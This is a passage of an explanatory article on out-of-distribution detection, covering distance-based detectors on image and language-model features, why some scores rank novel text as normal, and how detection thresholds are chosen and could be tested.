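To help choose between detectors, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a model to shortlist the scores likely to do well for a classifier, based on eight measurements of its neural collapse. They trained the model on classifiers with one architecture, whose results on OOD data they already knew, and tested it on classifiers with another. Compared with always using the strongest single score, the shortlists reduced the average shortfall from the best available score by 55% to 80%. However, this figure is based on the best score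 on each shortlist, and a builder without OOD data would not know which one that was.

### Distances in language-model features

Distance detectors for text have the same problems, and recent results are often worse than for images. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested two such detectors on the features of Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on the Pile, a large and varied collection of text.

| OOD text | Mahalanobis: AUROC, FPR95 | Nearest neighbours: AUROC, FPR95 |
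|---|---|---|
| 4chan | 0.353, 92.9% | 0.393, 98.9% |
| Reports | 0.547, 87.8% | 0.594, 93.3% |
| Covid | 0.755, 98.1% | 0.706, 99.0% |
| Clinical | 0.757, 90.8% | 0.756, 95.9% |
| Twitter | 0.979, 10.9% | 0.815, 61.1% |

FPR95 again takes its threshold from the test scores. Random scores would give an FPR95 of 95%, so on the Covid texts both detectors did worse than chance at that threshold, despite AUROCs above 0.7. The paper's new detector had an average AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.678 for the Mahalanobis distance, but its average FPR95 was still 55.8%.

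The AUROCs below 0.5 for 4chan mean that both detectors usually ranked the OOD text as more normal than the normal text. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) investigated such reversals in Qwen3-0.6B, another small language model. Its detector uses nine numbers to summarise how an input's internal representation changes from layer to layer, then measures their Mahalanobis distance from a set of 200 to 250 normal examples.

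With ordinary tweets as normal data and hate speech as OOD data, the distance had an AUROC of 0.444, which is worse than chance: hate speech tended to get smaller distances than ordinary tweets. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine features, so the features did contain useful information.

The hateful tweets were on average further from the centre of the normal data, but they were also closer together. The average squared distance of a group is the squared distance of its own centre plus its spread around that centre, so a group with a distant centre can still have a smaller average squared distance than the normal data if its spread is small enough. Suppose normal inputs have one feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. The average squared distance is 1 for normal inputs and 0.25 +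 0.25 = 0.5 for OOD ones. A distance threshold of 1.96 flags 5% of normal inputs but only about 0.2% of OOD ones.

Reversing the score would help in this case but not in general. The same detector had an AUROC of 0.742 for spam, which varied more than ordinary messages. The builder cannot determine from normal data alone whether to reverse the score for the next novelty.

Saghir also found that another score had an AUROC of 0.919 for spam, but this fell to 0.530 when spam and ordinary messages had similar lengths. A threshold on that score would mostly have separated messages by length.

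Saghir did not set a threshold. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a safety filter for language models, flags prompts whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds a "predefined threshold". *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tests classifiers of malicious prompts rather than distance detectors, but follows a stricter procedure. It chooses the threshold that maximises a version of F1 on labelled validation prompts and keeps it for every OOD test. The models that ranked prompts best were not always the best at low false-alarm rates.

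### Why builders rely on trial and error

Builders cannot calculate a miss rate without knowing what novel inputs will look like, so they use whatever examples are available. This is reasonable if the examples resemble the threats that matter, as they might after a careful safety analysis of a particular machine, but it can fail if they don't, as the tile defects show.

Another obstacle is that researchers who publish a detector cannot know how harmful each kind of error would be for every user. The 95% convention sets the threshold without this information, but a hospital and a photo-sorting app are unlikely to need the same threshold.

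Distributional assumptions also fail, and the chi-squared threshold is very sensitive to small errors in the Gaussian model. People who build detectors therefore have good reason to set thresholds from real scores, as conformal calibration does.

Researchers have little incentive to test fixed thresholds, because benchmarks rank detectors by AUROC and FPR95. Dang and colleagues call the usual treatment of threshold selection "somewhat nebulous" and say it often amounts to advice to accept a high proportion of normal data.

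There is still a good case for these benchmarks. AUROC measures the quality of a score separately from the harm errors cause, which differs between users. Each user can easily recalibrate the threshold with local normal data, but no threshold can fix a score that ranks novel inputs as normal. Benchmarks are also the main source of evidence about misses, since theory provides no general bound. For example, a benchmark table revealed the Mahalanobis detector's failure on Places365.

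Researchers could test fixed thresholds with only a small change to the routine. They could set one threshold on half of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and measure false alarms on the other half. With 5,000 calibration images and a 5% target, the true false-alarm rate would be within about 0.6 percentage points of the target in 95% of cases. They could then report the misses at that threshold for each OOD dataset. They could also repeat the test with targets of 1% or 0.1%, because most flags at a 5% false-alarm rate are wrong when OOD inputs are rare.
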